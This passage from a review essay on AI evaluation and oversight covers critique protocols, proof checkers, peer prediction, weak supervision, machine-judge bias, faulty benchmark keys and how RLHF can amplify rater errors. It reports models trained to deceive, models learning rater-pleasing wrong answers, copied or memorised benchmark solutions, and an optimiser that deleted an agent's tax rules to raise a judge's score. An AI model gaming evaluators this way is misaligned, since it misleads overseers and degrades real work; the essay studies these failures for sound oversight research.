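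Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models and obtained almost the same rankings. But people had settled only 44 of the disputes about answers, so replacing them could do little to change a ranking based on 1,897 results. A separate, more informative test used the judgments of GPT-5.4, a stronger model, as the standard of correctness. By that standard, GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly but judged 95.3% of the critiques correctly. This supports the idea that recognising an error takes much less ability than avoiding one. However, most of the critiques in the main experiment were sound. The panels of models unanimously upheld 566 and rejected only 10, so the experiment rarely tested whether a weak judge would resist a false but convincing critique.

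To estimate how many wrong answers survive, Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare pairs of surviving answers to the same question. The two answers contradicted each other in 4.2% of 3,779 pairs, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% among the four strongest models. They take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers will survive as models improve. But two models that make the same mistake give compatible answers, so the comparison cannot detect errors that the strongest models share.

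Marro and colleagues acknowledge that later critics may refute an answer that today's critics could not. They see this as an advantage, because a developer can run stronger critics on the old questions instead of paying experts to write new ones. They are more worried that models might learn to make errors that a bounded verifier cannot detect, in which case the scores would give false assurance.

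In the running example, the result depends heavily on the verifier. Suppose that critics find the flaw in 80% of wrong answers and that a person shown a real flaw recognises it 90% of the time. The person then rejects 72% of wrong answers, including on questions where a misconception leads a rater working alone to pick the wrong answer 80% of the time. But if the misconception concerns the disputed step, the person may recognise the flaw only 20% of the time and so reject only 16% of those wrong answers.

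### Tests and proof checkers

A computer program can also be the verifier. Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step of a formally written proof follows from fixed rules. These methods don't need a person who could have produced the work, but they do need someone who knows what it should achieve. For example, if the tests for a sorting program check only that its output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

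Marro and colleagues doubt that formal verification can solve the general problem, because many tasks are hard to express formally, the formal statement may be wrong, and proof checking does not scale. On scaling, they argue that people could have informally checked any proof short enough to inspect, and that if a proof is too long, people have to trust the AI system they wanted to evaluate.

This last argument is weak, because people can rely on a formal proof that is too long for them to inspect. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The referees were almost sure that it was right but could not check all of its computer calculations. Hales then led a project to write the proof in formal language, and in 2014 proof checkers confirmed it. In 2022 mathematicians finished checking in Lean a difficult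 theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze, after Scholze had said he still had some doubts about the proof. A proof checker applies the same rules to every proof, regardless of its author or length. People therefore have to trust the checker, which they can examine once, but not an AI system that found the proof. A more serious obstacle is the effort of writing formal proofs, since the Kepler project took more than a decade. But AI systems are rapidly getting better at this work, as Marro and colleagues acknowledge.

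The formal statement may still not mean what was intended. In Lean, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, so if somebody forgets to exclude a zero denominator, the statement may be provable but mean something else. The risk is smaller for a famous conjecture, because many experts know what it should mean and can check the formal version. A question that a model has just written has no such experts, so somebody who understands the subject must read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually far less work than checking the proof.

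Tasks outside mathematics and software also remain hard to express formally. Nobody has a formal definition of a sound medical diagnosis or a fair summary of a court case. Some steps in such work can still be checked one at a time, and for those steps a protocol based on critiques has an advantage over a proof checker.

### Consistency checks

An evaluator can sometimes detect errors without knowing any answers, because two contradictory verdicts cannot both be right. If two raters like those in the running example judge the same questions, they will disagree on about 26% of them. One rater must be wrong each time, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 87%. A developer can calculate this limit without an answer key, but it is well above the raters' true accuracy of 66.5% because it counts every question on which both raters are wrong as though both were right.

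Consistency checks can thus prove only that judges are unreliable, since two judges who always agree will pass even if they share every misconception. The checks are most useful for ruling out bad judges with little effort before experts spend time on the rest.

### Peer prediction

Economists have designed payment schemes that encourage people to report honestly when nobody can verify their reports. One family of schemes, called peer prediction, pays people according to how well their reports help to predict other people's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, called the expert, estimates how likely a second participant's answer is, first without seeing the first participant's answer and then after seeing it. The first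 participant's score is

log P(second answer | first answer) − log P(second answer)

If the first answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, the score is log 3, or 1.1. If it misleads the expert and lowers the estimate to 10%, the score is −0.7. Each participant's final score is an average over all the others.

The scheme assumes that an informed answer helps predict a less informed one, while the reverse is seldom true. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. The expert only has to predict answers, not say which is right. By contrast, *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) has each model rank all the anonymised answers, so it depends on the models' ability to judge quality.

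In theory, if all the models share the same prior beliefs about how the participants' answers are related, no participant gains by lying while the others are honest, and no other stable pattern of behaviour gives them a higher reward than honesty. Qiu and colleagues prove that an approximate version of this result holds when beliefs differ, provided there are many varied participants and experts. Neither result covers participants who collude.

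In their main training experiment, they first taught an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, using 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, treating the answer with the higher peer-prediction score as better. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well.

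Qiu and colleagues also measured how closely several kinds of score tracked the correctness of individual answers. The correlations were low, partly because each answer was marked either correct or incorrect.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency | Machine judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
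| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Machine judges improved with size, but peer prediction worked best with a small expert and favored misleading answers when the expert was large. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert relies on the first participant's answer to predict the second's, so a misleading first answer does more damage to its prediction. A strong expert can work out much of the second answer without the first. The researchers recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers. The method therefore still needs an answer key at the start, and the expert that does best on those questions may not do best on harder ones.

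The results also varied by subject. Averaged by field, the scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82) but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02). In general knowledge, higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy (−0.56). When at least half of the participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored them higher than the others. A much smaller expert did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

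Even if it works perfectly, peer prediction rewards participants only for reporting what they believe. The raters in the running example would report their misconceptions honestly, and their answers would still be right only 66.5% of the time. The method is therefore better suited to a model that knows the answer but hides it than to one that is mistaken.

### Training on weak labels or none

Developers may also train on imperfect labels and hope that a capable model learns the task instead of the labeller's mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. In each pair a small model, the supervisor, labelled the training data for a larger one, the student.

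| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The student trained on weak labels outperformed its supervisor and made about two thirds of the gain that correct labels would have given. It did more than copy its supervisor, correctly answering 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right. It gained less on tasks where it and the supervisor already made similar mistakes.

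These supervisors were trained on correct labels for each task, so somebody knew the answers. The researchers also needed correct answers to find out that the student had generalised well. On a task where nobody knows the answers, a developer would struggle to tell whether a student had learned the truth or its supervisor's misconceptions.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, went further and used no labels. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A right answer earned 100 points, "I don't know" earned 50, and a wrong answer earned none. In the label-free version, they collected many answers from the model before this training, then rewarded it for giving the most common answer, or for abstaining when the answers disagreed.

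Across both models and three sets of questions, this raised the average score on new questions from 66.7 to 69.9. Training with the answer key raised it to 70.1. The grader's knowledge added little because a reward can only select among answers the model already gives, and the grader is absent when the model answers new questions. Yue and Vance estimate that a knowledgeable grader adds about one corrected answer per hundred new questions. Training mostly taught the models to use their own uncertainty.

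The result is useful to developers who lack an answer key, but it applies to recalling facts, where a model cannot reason its way to something it never learned. The method also relies on the model's settled opinions being right. A model with the same profile as the running example's raters would learn to answer the questions it knows, abstain when it would have guessed, and answer wrongly whenever it holds a misconception. It would score 50 + 15 + 0 = 65 points on average, slightly less than the 66.5 it would have scored by answering everything as before.

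Weak grading did much worse on open-ended work. Ye and Benton (*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, 2026) trained one model to write short stories and another to plan alignment experiments, with a stronger model standing in for a human expert. When a weak machine judge supplied all the rewards, the work improved at first and then got worse by the expert's standards. The peak gain was only 8% of what was possible for stories and 39% for plans. Regularly retraining the judge on the expert's written feedback recovered about 80% of the possible gain for stories with up to 20 times fewer expert gradings than full expert supervision, and all of it for plans with 10 times fewer. Developers using this approach need less expert judgement, but they still need some.

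### What machine judges know

Using a machine judge does not avoid the problem of the ignorant evaluator, because the judge has gaps in its own knowledge. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that a model's ability to grade answers to a question is closely linked to its ability to answer that question. Good overall agreement with human graders can hide a judge's poor grading on questions it could not have answered, much as the 66.5% average in the running example hides the misconceptions.

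Giving the judge a correct reference answer written by a person helps a lot. With good references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human graders better than the much stronger GPT-4o did with AI-written references. But someone who knows the answer has to write the reference, and it may be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference tend to accept wrong answers, while judges that rely only on a reference give low scores to correct answers it omits.

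Judges also tend to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models, and measured how much more often each judge and model made the same mistakes than their accuracy alone would predict. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The tendency remained for every judge after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. It also appeared between models from different families, so choosing a judge from another company does not guarantee impartial marks.

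These experiments used models that are now old, but current models also fall short on some kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If the link Krumdick and colleagues found between answering and grading also holds for such tasks, these models may be unreliable judges of them.

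If a judge's error rates are known, a developer can correct for them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes in its estimates the rates at which a judge accepts correct and wrong answers. As a basic example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and accepts 60% of a model's answers overall. The share that is correct is then (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 50%. The correction makes the overall score more accurate but does not identify which answers are wrong, and someone has to measure the two rates on answers already known to be correct or wrong.

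Researchers can create material of known quality by planting errors in it. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, needed a way to check 1,000 economics papers that AI had written for them. They compiled a classification of research errors, called CRED, and used it to build a benchmark that measures what share of a paper's errors an AI system detects. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, had found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July a model called Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in papers that contained a single error.

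This is strong evidence that AI critics can now do the job that Marro and colleagues' protocol gives them, at least for known types of error. It also suggests that the results from 2025 understate how well current models find faults. But finding a listed type of flaw is a narrower task than judging whether a whole paper is right, and the benchmark does not cover types of error missing from the classification. Detection also becomes less reliable when a paper contains several errors. The models' stated confidence is still too poor a guide to which papers a person can safely leave unread.

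## How often answer keys and raters are wrong, and whether their errors are shared

Averaging is enough if evaluators' errors are few and independent, so it matters how often real evaluators err and whether their errors are shared. Answer keys are the easiest to check because they don't change and other people can recheck them.

### Keys for school and university questions

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports an early audit of MMLU, in which people re-checked a sample of its questions by hand and estimated that 6.49% of all its questions contained errors. The errors were unevenly spread across subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions were faulty, and the answer key was wrong for 30%.

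According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Yue and Vance had twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answer 5,406 MMLU questions to find keys that might be wrong. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key. The earlier expert review had already found 34 of these keys to be wrong. Yue and Vance judged the other 35 themselves, found 29 more wrong keys and left six questions unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63 resolved questions. One question asked what happens to US net exports and GDP when somebody imports an entertainment system made in China. The answer in the key was that both fall, while the models chose the answer that only net exports fall.

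When all the models give the same answer and it differs from the key, that is a reliable sign that the key is wrong, but this check misses most bad keys. The expert review had found 85 errors in these questions, and on 51 of them at least one model gave the key's answer or the models gave different answers from one another.

Marks can be wrong even when the answer key is correct. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab distinguish ambiguous questions, wrong keys and grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". They examined a public leaderboard's grading of the first 100 GSM8K questions and judged about 30 of the questions invalid. Roughly 28 of these were grading faults and only one was a wrong key. They put GSM8K's error rate at up to 5%, but they also count 88 invalid questions among 997, which is nearly 9%. Revising the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest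 to second place. Grading faults could explain such a jump, because a model that habitually writes "$4.00" loses a mark on every question about money.

To avoid reading every question in nine benchmarks, the Stanford researchers looked at which models had answered each one correctly. Models that do well overall should also do better on any single question, so a question that strong models get wrong and weak ones get right is suspect. Experts checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark and confirmed that up to 84% of them were faulty. The method misses questions where strong models repeat the answer key's error, because the pattern of answers looks normal.

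### Keys for expert-level questions

Error rates are higher on questions that few people can answer. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 such questions, designed to be too hard for the leading models of the time. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, checked 321 of the chemistry and biology questions. Its agent and some outside experts compared each official answer with published research. About 30% of the answers contradicted peer-reviewed papers, 50% were supported and 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's makers found an error rate of 18% in their own check.

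Ríos traces the errors to the makers' practice of keeping only questions that leading models failed. A model also "fails" a question when its answer is correct but the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key, and the models never match a wrong key but answer 80% of the other questions correctly. The makers would then keep every question with a wrong key but only a fifth of the others, so the share with wrong keys would rise from 5% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.19), or about 21%.

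Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the entire exam. For each question, outside experts separately judged the problem, the answer and the worked solution, and AI models made eight attempts at it. In-house experts then approved 668 questions unchanged. Where a fault looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and the in-house experts settled on a final version. This produced 1,143 corrected questions. The experts could not reach a verdict on the remaining 689.

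Some of the corrections changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the questions whose problem or answer had changed and 7.8 points on the exam as a whole, so those questions make up about 26% of the exam if its scores on the others stayed the same. One of the changed questions asked about a method in which one AI model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. The original key said that a model would sometimes reject an identical copy's drafts because of tiny numerical differences in the hardware, but in theory it accepts them all.

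The true error rate is unknown, especially outside mathematics and biology, because 689 questions remain undecided. In physics, engineering and the humanities, reviewers could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers that had not passed the first stage, and they could not settle most of the others with the expertise available. Since models helped to find the faults, the corrected keys may also lean slightly towards the answers models give.

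Error rates were no lower in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, even though mathematics has clearer answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that this version addressed errors in 42% of the problems, though some of these errors may have been less serious.

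A model can also audit an answer key. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes a review by Claude Opus 5.5 of 612 medical questions, most of which other models had disagreed on or got wrong. It answered each question itself and then rated the key, without seeing the other models' answers. Of its 136 objections, 125 were upheld on a second review, but few of these were to plainly wrong keys. On the 445 questions where the leading models had disagreed, 60 objections were upheld. Four were to wrong keys, two were to outdated keys, and the rest were to questions that were ambiguous or had a second, equally defensible answer. Clinicians have not yet confirmed these judgements.

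### Tests for computer code

Coding benchmarks use tests that run the model's program instead of an answer key, and these tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of the 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team re-checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82, which is 16% of the benchmark even if all the others are sound. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function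 called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks, but later withdrew that advice. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which two groups then reviewed. AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two groups differed most over tests that were too lenient, which the engineers reported more than twice as often.

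The best models nevertheless pass 80.3% of these tasks, so if about 30% are broken, the models must be passing some of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain part of this. Copying may explain more of it. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' own records.

Audits that start from failed solutions tend to find tests that reject correct work but miss those that accept bad work. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) instead examined successful solutions on SWE-bench Verified in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*. For a typical agent among the top 30, stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the solutions that had passed.

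### How a faulty key can reverse a ranking

Suppose an answer key is wrong on 8% of its questions. A model that is always right scores 92%. A second model is right on 95% of the questions the key gets right and repeats every error in the key. It scores 0.95 × 92% + 8% = 95.4% and ranks above the first model, although its true accuracy is 87.4%.

More generally, if e is the share of wrong keys, q is a model's accuracy on the sound questions and s is the share of the key's errors that it repeats, then

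score = (1 − e) · q + e · s

Throughout the table, e is 8% and q is 95%, and the second model is assumed to answer a question correctly whenever it does not repeat the key's error.

| Share of the key's errors that the second model repeats | Its true accuracy | Its score | Score of the model that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.4% | 87.4% | 92% |
| 50% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 92% |
| 75% | 89.4% | 93.4% | 92% |
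| 100% | 87.4% | 95.4% | 92% |

The ranking reverses once the second model repeats more than 57.5% of the key's errors. If its mistakes were independent of the key's, the better model would stay well ahead. On four-option questions, a model that errs 5% of the time and picks its wrong answers at random would match a wrong key less than 2% of the time. Wrong keys therefore lower every model's score, but they help the worse model overtake the better one only if it shares their errors.

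GPQA is a set of difficult science questions. Experts who tried to answer each other's questions matched the writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% if cases where an expert admitted a mistake are counted as matches. In a post on an NYU website, one of GPQA's creators treats 74% as a ceiling for the full set. A model that scores much higher has probably become better at predicting the question writers' mistakes, which is possible when the mistakes follow common misconceptions. The ceiling is higher for the "diamond" subset that most developers use, because its questions had to pass a stricter check by two experts.

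A model can also match a faulty key by remembering it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. In one case, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes in its written reasoning. A better programmer who didn't remember those notes would probably have failed. *Are We Done with MMLU?* likewise suggests that models which match wrong MMLU keys may have seen the questions in training.

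Most of the corrections had smaller effects. For the seven models whose results Zhai and colleagues list, correcting the exam raised scores by 7.8 to 11.5 points and changed the order only by breaking a tie. Removing the 125 disputed medical questions raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points, and again changed the order only by breaking a tie between two models.

Dong and colleagues' stronger tests gave better information about which agents belong at the top. After the correction, only five of the top 30 agents were statistically indistinguishable from the leader, down from 23. The correction also reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores had differed. But deleting the same share of successes at random reversed about as many, so the old order of close neighbours was mostly noise.

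### Votes on questions with a right answer

Preference votes are harder to audit because most prompts have no single right answer. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) took votes cast on Arena between April and July 2025 and selected 2,773 mathematics prompts that do have a single right answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers, and the researchers kept the 2,143 prompts on which the two models agreed.

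In 23% of these cases, one answer was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time. Some of the remaining votes may have been ties rather than votes for the wrong answer. The mistakes tended to involve complicated formulas or exact calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. The prompts on which the two models disagreed were probably harder than average, so voters may do worse on mathematics as a whole. The models could also have made the same mistake in marking an answer, which would make a correct vote look wrong.

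When both answers were right, voters picked a winner 56% of the time. These choices were not necessarily errors, since one correct explanation can be clearer than another. But voters also picked a winner 79% of the time when the prompt was just a greeting, and those choices seem more arbitrary because the replies were often nearly identical.

The 74% figure does not show whether averaging would work, because voters' mistakes could be scattered or concentrated on the same prompts.

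Experiments that vary the wording of answers give clearer evidence of systematic error. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles, and compared the faults crowdworkers marked with those experts found. Crowdworkers underestimated factual errors more when the answer was assertive. A confident tone affects many raters in the same direction, so another rater from the same pool is likely to miss the same error.

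### Evaluators of AI agents

The same distinction between consistency and correctness matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran customer-service agents on 90 airline and retail tasks, for a total of 2,160 runs, and scored every run with four automatic evaluators:

- An answer key compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one.
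- A machine judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the agent's actions.
- A second version of the judge also reads the company's policy.
- A simple rule checks whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change, and left it alone otherwise.

Im and a second person independently judged whether the agent handled the request correctly in 120 of the runs, then resolved their disagreements. The table compares the evaluators with these human verdicts. Im weighted the figures to represent all 2,160 runs.

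| Evaluator | Agreed with the people | Passed a run that people failed | Failed a run that people passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Machine judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Machine judge with the policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |

When the machine judge scored the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the answer key on only 56.2% of runs. Its errors almost all favoured the agent, so scoring the runs again would barely help. Both versions of the judge passed all 11 of the 120 runs in which the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that did not qualify.

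A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11 without the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that people considered fully correct. The policy made the judge stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad ones.

The human standard was itself uncertain on some points. The two people initially agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 84% of the runs, but on whether it had followed the policy in only 65%. After meeting to clarify the criteria, they judged the policy question again and agreed on 74%. None of the four evaluators matched the final policy verdicts better than simply labeling every run compliant would.

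### Do different evaluators make the same mistakes?

There is much more evidence about shared errors in AI models than in people. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with over 12,000 questions. When two models missed the same question, they tended to pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. A wrong answer key would produce the same pattern, because two models that gave the right answer would be marked as making the same mistake.

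Somebody has to check the key to tell these explanations apart. In Yue and Vance's audit, the key was wrong in every resolved case where twelve models disagreed with it. The medical audit found more shared mistakes. On 94 questions, at least eight of the twelve models agreed on an answer that differed from the key's, and the auditor kept the key's answer on 35 of them. If the auditor was right, most of the models gave the same wrong answer to those 35 questions.

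Official corrections provide a cleaner test because the right answer does not depend on an auditor's opinion. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions whose answers had changed when a published text, such as an EU law or internet standard, was officially corrected. The models were not given the documents. Of the 295 answers, 57 matched the published error, 70 matched the correction and the rest matched neither.

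All five models repeated the error on three of the 59 questions. If each answer had an independent 57/295 chance of repeating it, we would expect about 0.02 such questions. One of the three concerned a safety test for plastics that touch food. The models said the test was optional, as the law originally stated, but the corrected law makes it mandatory. The models had probably learned from copies of the same uncorrected text, although some questions may also have been easier to get wrong.

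In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models graded about 1,000 short answers and made 154, 159 and 169 errors, judged against the reference marks. If their errors were independent, all three would have been wrong on about four of the same answers, but they were all wrong on 89. With so many shared errors, averaging did not help, and the combined scores had 156 errors, two more than the best model made alone. Some of the 89 may be errors in the reference marks, but averaging the models' scores would not reveal which ones.

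The evidence about people is less direct. Carro and colleagues' participants often held false beliefs, but the topics were little known. The history of SWE-bench Verified suggests that experts can share a blind spot too, since dozens of faulty problems had passed review by three experts. The reviewers may all have missed the faults because a test can look reasonable until a correct solution fails it.

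Errors could also be shared because raters work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress or distressing material may change which answers raters prefer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rested raters choose the better answer 70% of the time and exhausted raters 30%, perhaps because exhausted raters favour the more soothing answer. If 60% of the judgements come from exhausted raters, the better answer gets only 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46% of the votes. Collecting more votes under the same conditions would not correct this.

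Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to measure this effect, along with five predictions and a plan for a pilot study of publicly available models, but they have not measured it. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and less comes from people who compare chatbot answers. Preference datasets seldom record the rater's workload, breaks or earlier tasks, so nobody can test the idea on most existing data.

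### An audit that would settle the question

These findings are evidence against assuming that evaluators' errors are few and independent. Answer keys for difficult benchmarks are often wrong, and AI models share errors often enough to make voting among them less reliable. Human raters also make frequent errors, some of them biased in one direction, but no study described here measures how often most raters are wrong about the same question.

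Measuring how often answer keys and raters are wrong, and whether they share errors, would require a random sample of questions. Samples of questions that models fail overstate the error rate and miss the errors that models share with the key. Several raters would judge each question without seeing one another's answers. The right answers would have to come from a source independent of the raters' opinions, such as a calculation, a laboratory measurement or an official correction.

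In the running example, the audit could easily distinguish independent errors from shared ones if five raters judged each of 400 questions. If every rater had an independent 33.5% chance of being wrong on each question, all five would be wrong on 0.335⁵ = 0.4% of the questions, or about two. With the example's mixture of knowledge, guesses and misconceptions, all five would be wrong on 0.3 × 0.5⁵ + 0.2 × 0.8⁵ = 7.5%, or about 30.

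The audit would require 2,000 judgements. Chiang and colleagues' graduate students needed three to five minutes per pair to check facts, and at that rate the audit would take 100 to 167 hours. If the organisers also recorded when each rater worked, for how long and on what material, the data would provide a first test of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis.

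## Whether training amplifies evaluators' errors

Errors in a benchmark affect only the measurement of a system, but training on the same faulty judgements changes the system itself, making it more likely to give the kinds of answers evaluators approved, including those they approved by mistake. Training amplifies an evaluator's errors if the system afterwards gives more wrong answers, or wrong answers that evaluators are more likely to approve. A simple theoretical argument shows that this can happen when errors are systematic. The experimental evidence is harder to interpret, partly because the best-known study has serious flaws.

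### How approval and correctness come apart

Suppose two systems answer the questions in the running example, and a rater approves an answer whenever they would pick it over the alternative. The truthful system always gives the right answer. The rater-pleasing system gives whichever answer raters are more likely to prefer, and chooses at random when they have no preference.

| Type of question | Questions per 100 | Truthful system: approved answers | Rater-pleasing system: approved answers | Rater-pleasing system: right answers |
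|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters know the subject | 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50 |
| Raters guess | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Raters share a misconception | 20 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| All questions | 100 | 66.5 | 78.5 | 65 |

Raters approve 78.5% of the rater-pleasing system's answers and 66.5% of the truthful system's, although the rater-pleasing system is wrong on 35% of the questions. Training that rewards approval will therefore favour the rater-pleasing system. During training, a system tries different answers, and those that score well become more likely. On a question raters have a misconception about, the wrong answer scores well four times out of five, so the system can learn to give it without intending to mislead or having a theory of what raters believe.

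RLHF normally stops short of this extreme, because it includes a penalty for moving away from the starting system. When there are two possible answers, the system that best balances reward against the penalty λ multiplies its starting odds of giving the right answer by

exp((r_right − r_wrong) / λ)

where r_right and r_wrong are the reward model's scores for the two answers. A smaller λ means stronger training.

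Suppose a system starts out right on 70% of questions of every type, or odds of 7 to 3, and the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly. On the questions raters know, the right answer scores ln 19 higher than the wrong one, so training at λ = 1 multiplies the odds by 19 and raises accuracy to 98%. On the misconceived questions, the right answer scores ln 4 lower, so the odds fall to 7 to 12 and accuracy to 37%. On the guessed questions, the two answers score the same, so accuracy stays at 70%.

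| Strength of training | Right answers | Approved answers | Share of wrong answers that raters approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 56.6% | 33.5% |
| λ = 1 | 77.3% | 73.1% | 64.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 76.9% | 69.6% |
| λ = 0.25 | 71.2% | 78.4% | 70.6% |
| No penalty | 71% | 78.5% | 70.7% |

Accuracy rises at first and then falls almost back to where it began, while approval keeps rising. A developer who watched only approval would see no reason to stop training. The share of wrong answers that raters approve also doubles, although the raters are no worse than before, because training has removed errors they could see and added errors on questions they misunderstand.

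A system that starts out nearly certain of the right answer is more resistant, but this only delays the damage. If it starts out right on 99% of the misconceived questions, it is still right on 96% of them at λ = 1, but on only 28% at λ = 0.25.

### How a reward model spreads an error

The reward model has to score answers that no human has rated, using patterns in the ratings it was trained on. If the wrong answers that raters preferred tended to sound confident, the reward model may learn to score confident answers higher, even on subjects where the raters had no misconceptions.

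*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains why models tend to learn such rules. A simple rule like "agree with the user" can account for many ratings at once, so learning it greatly reduces training error. Isolated mistakes follow no rule and are harder to learn. This difference may be why students trained by a weaker model avoid some but not all of their teacher's errors.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a small case in which a program was rewriting an AI agent's instructions to raise the agent's score from a machine judge. Because of a reversed label, the judge counted the agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses as mistakes. The program then deleted the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job.

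### Which errors training can exploit

The most systematic evidence comes from studies of automatic checkers, which compare a system's answers with a key or run its code. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of what happens when these checkers make mistakes and concluded that the kind of mistake matters more than its frequency.

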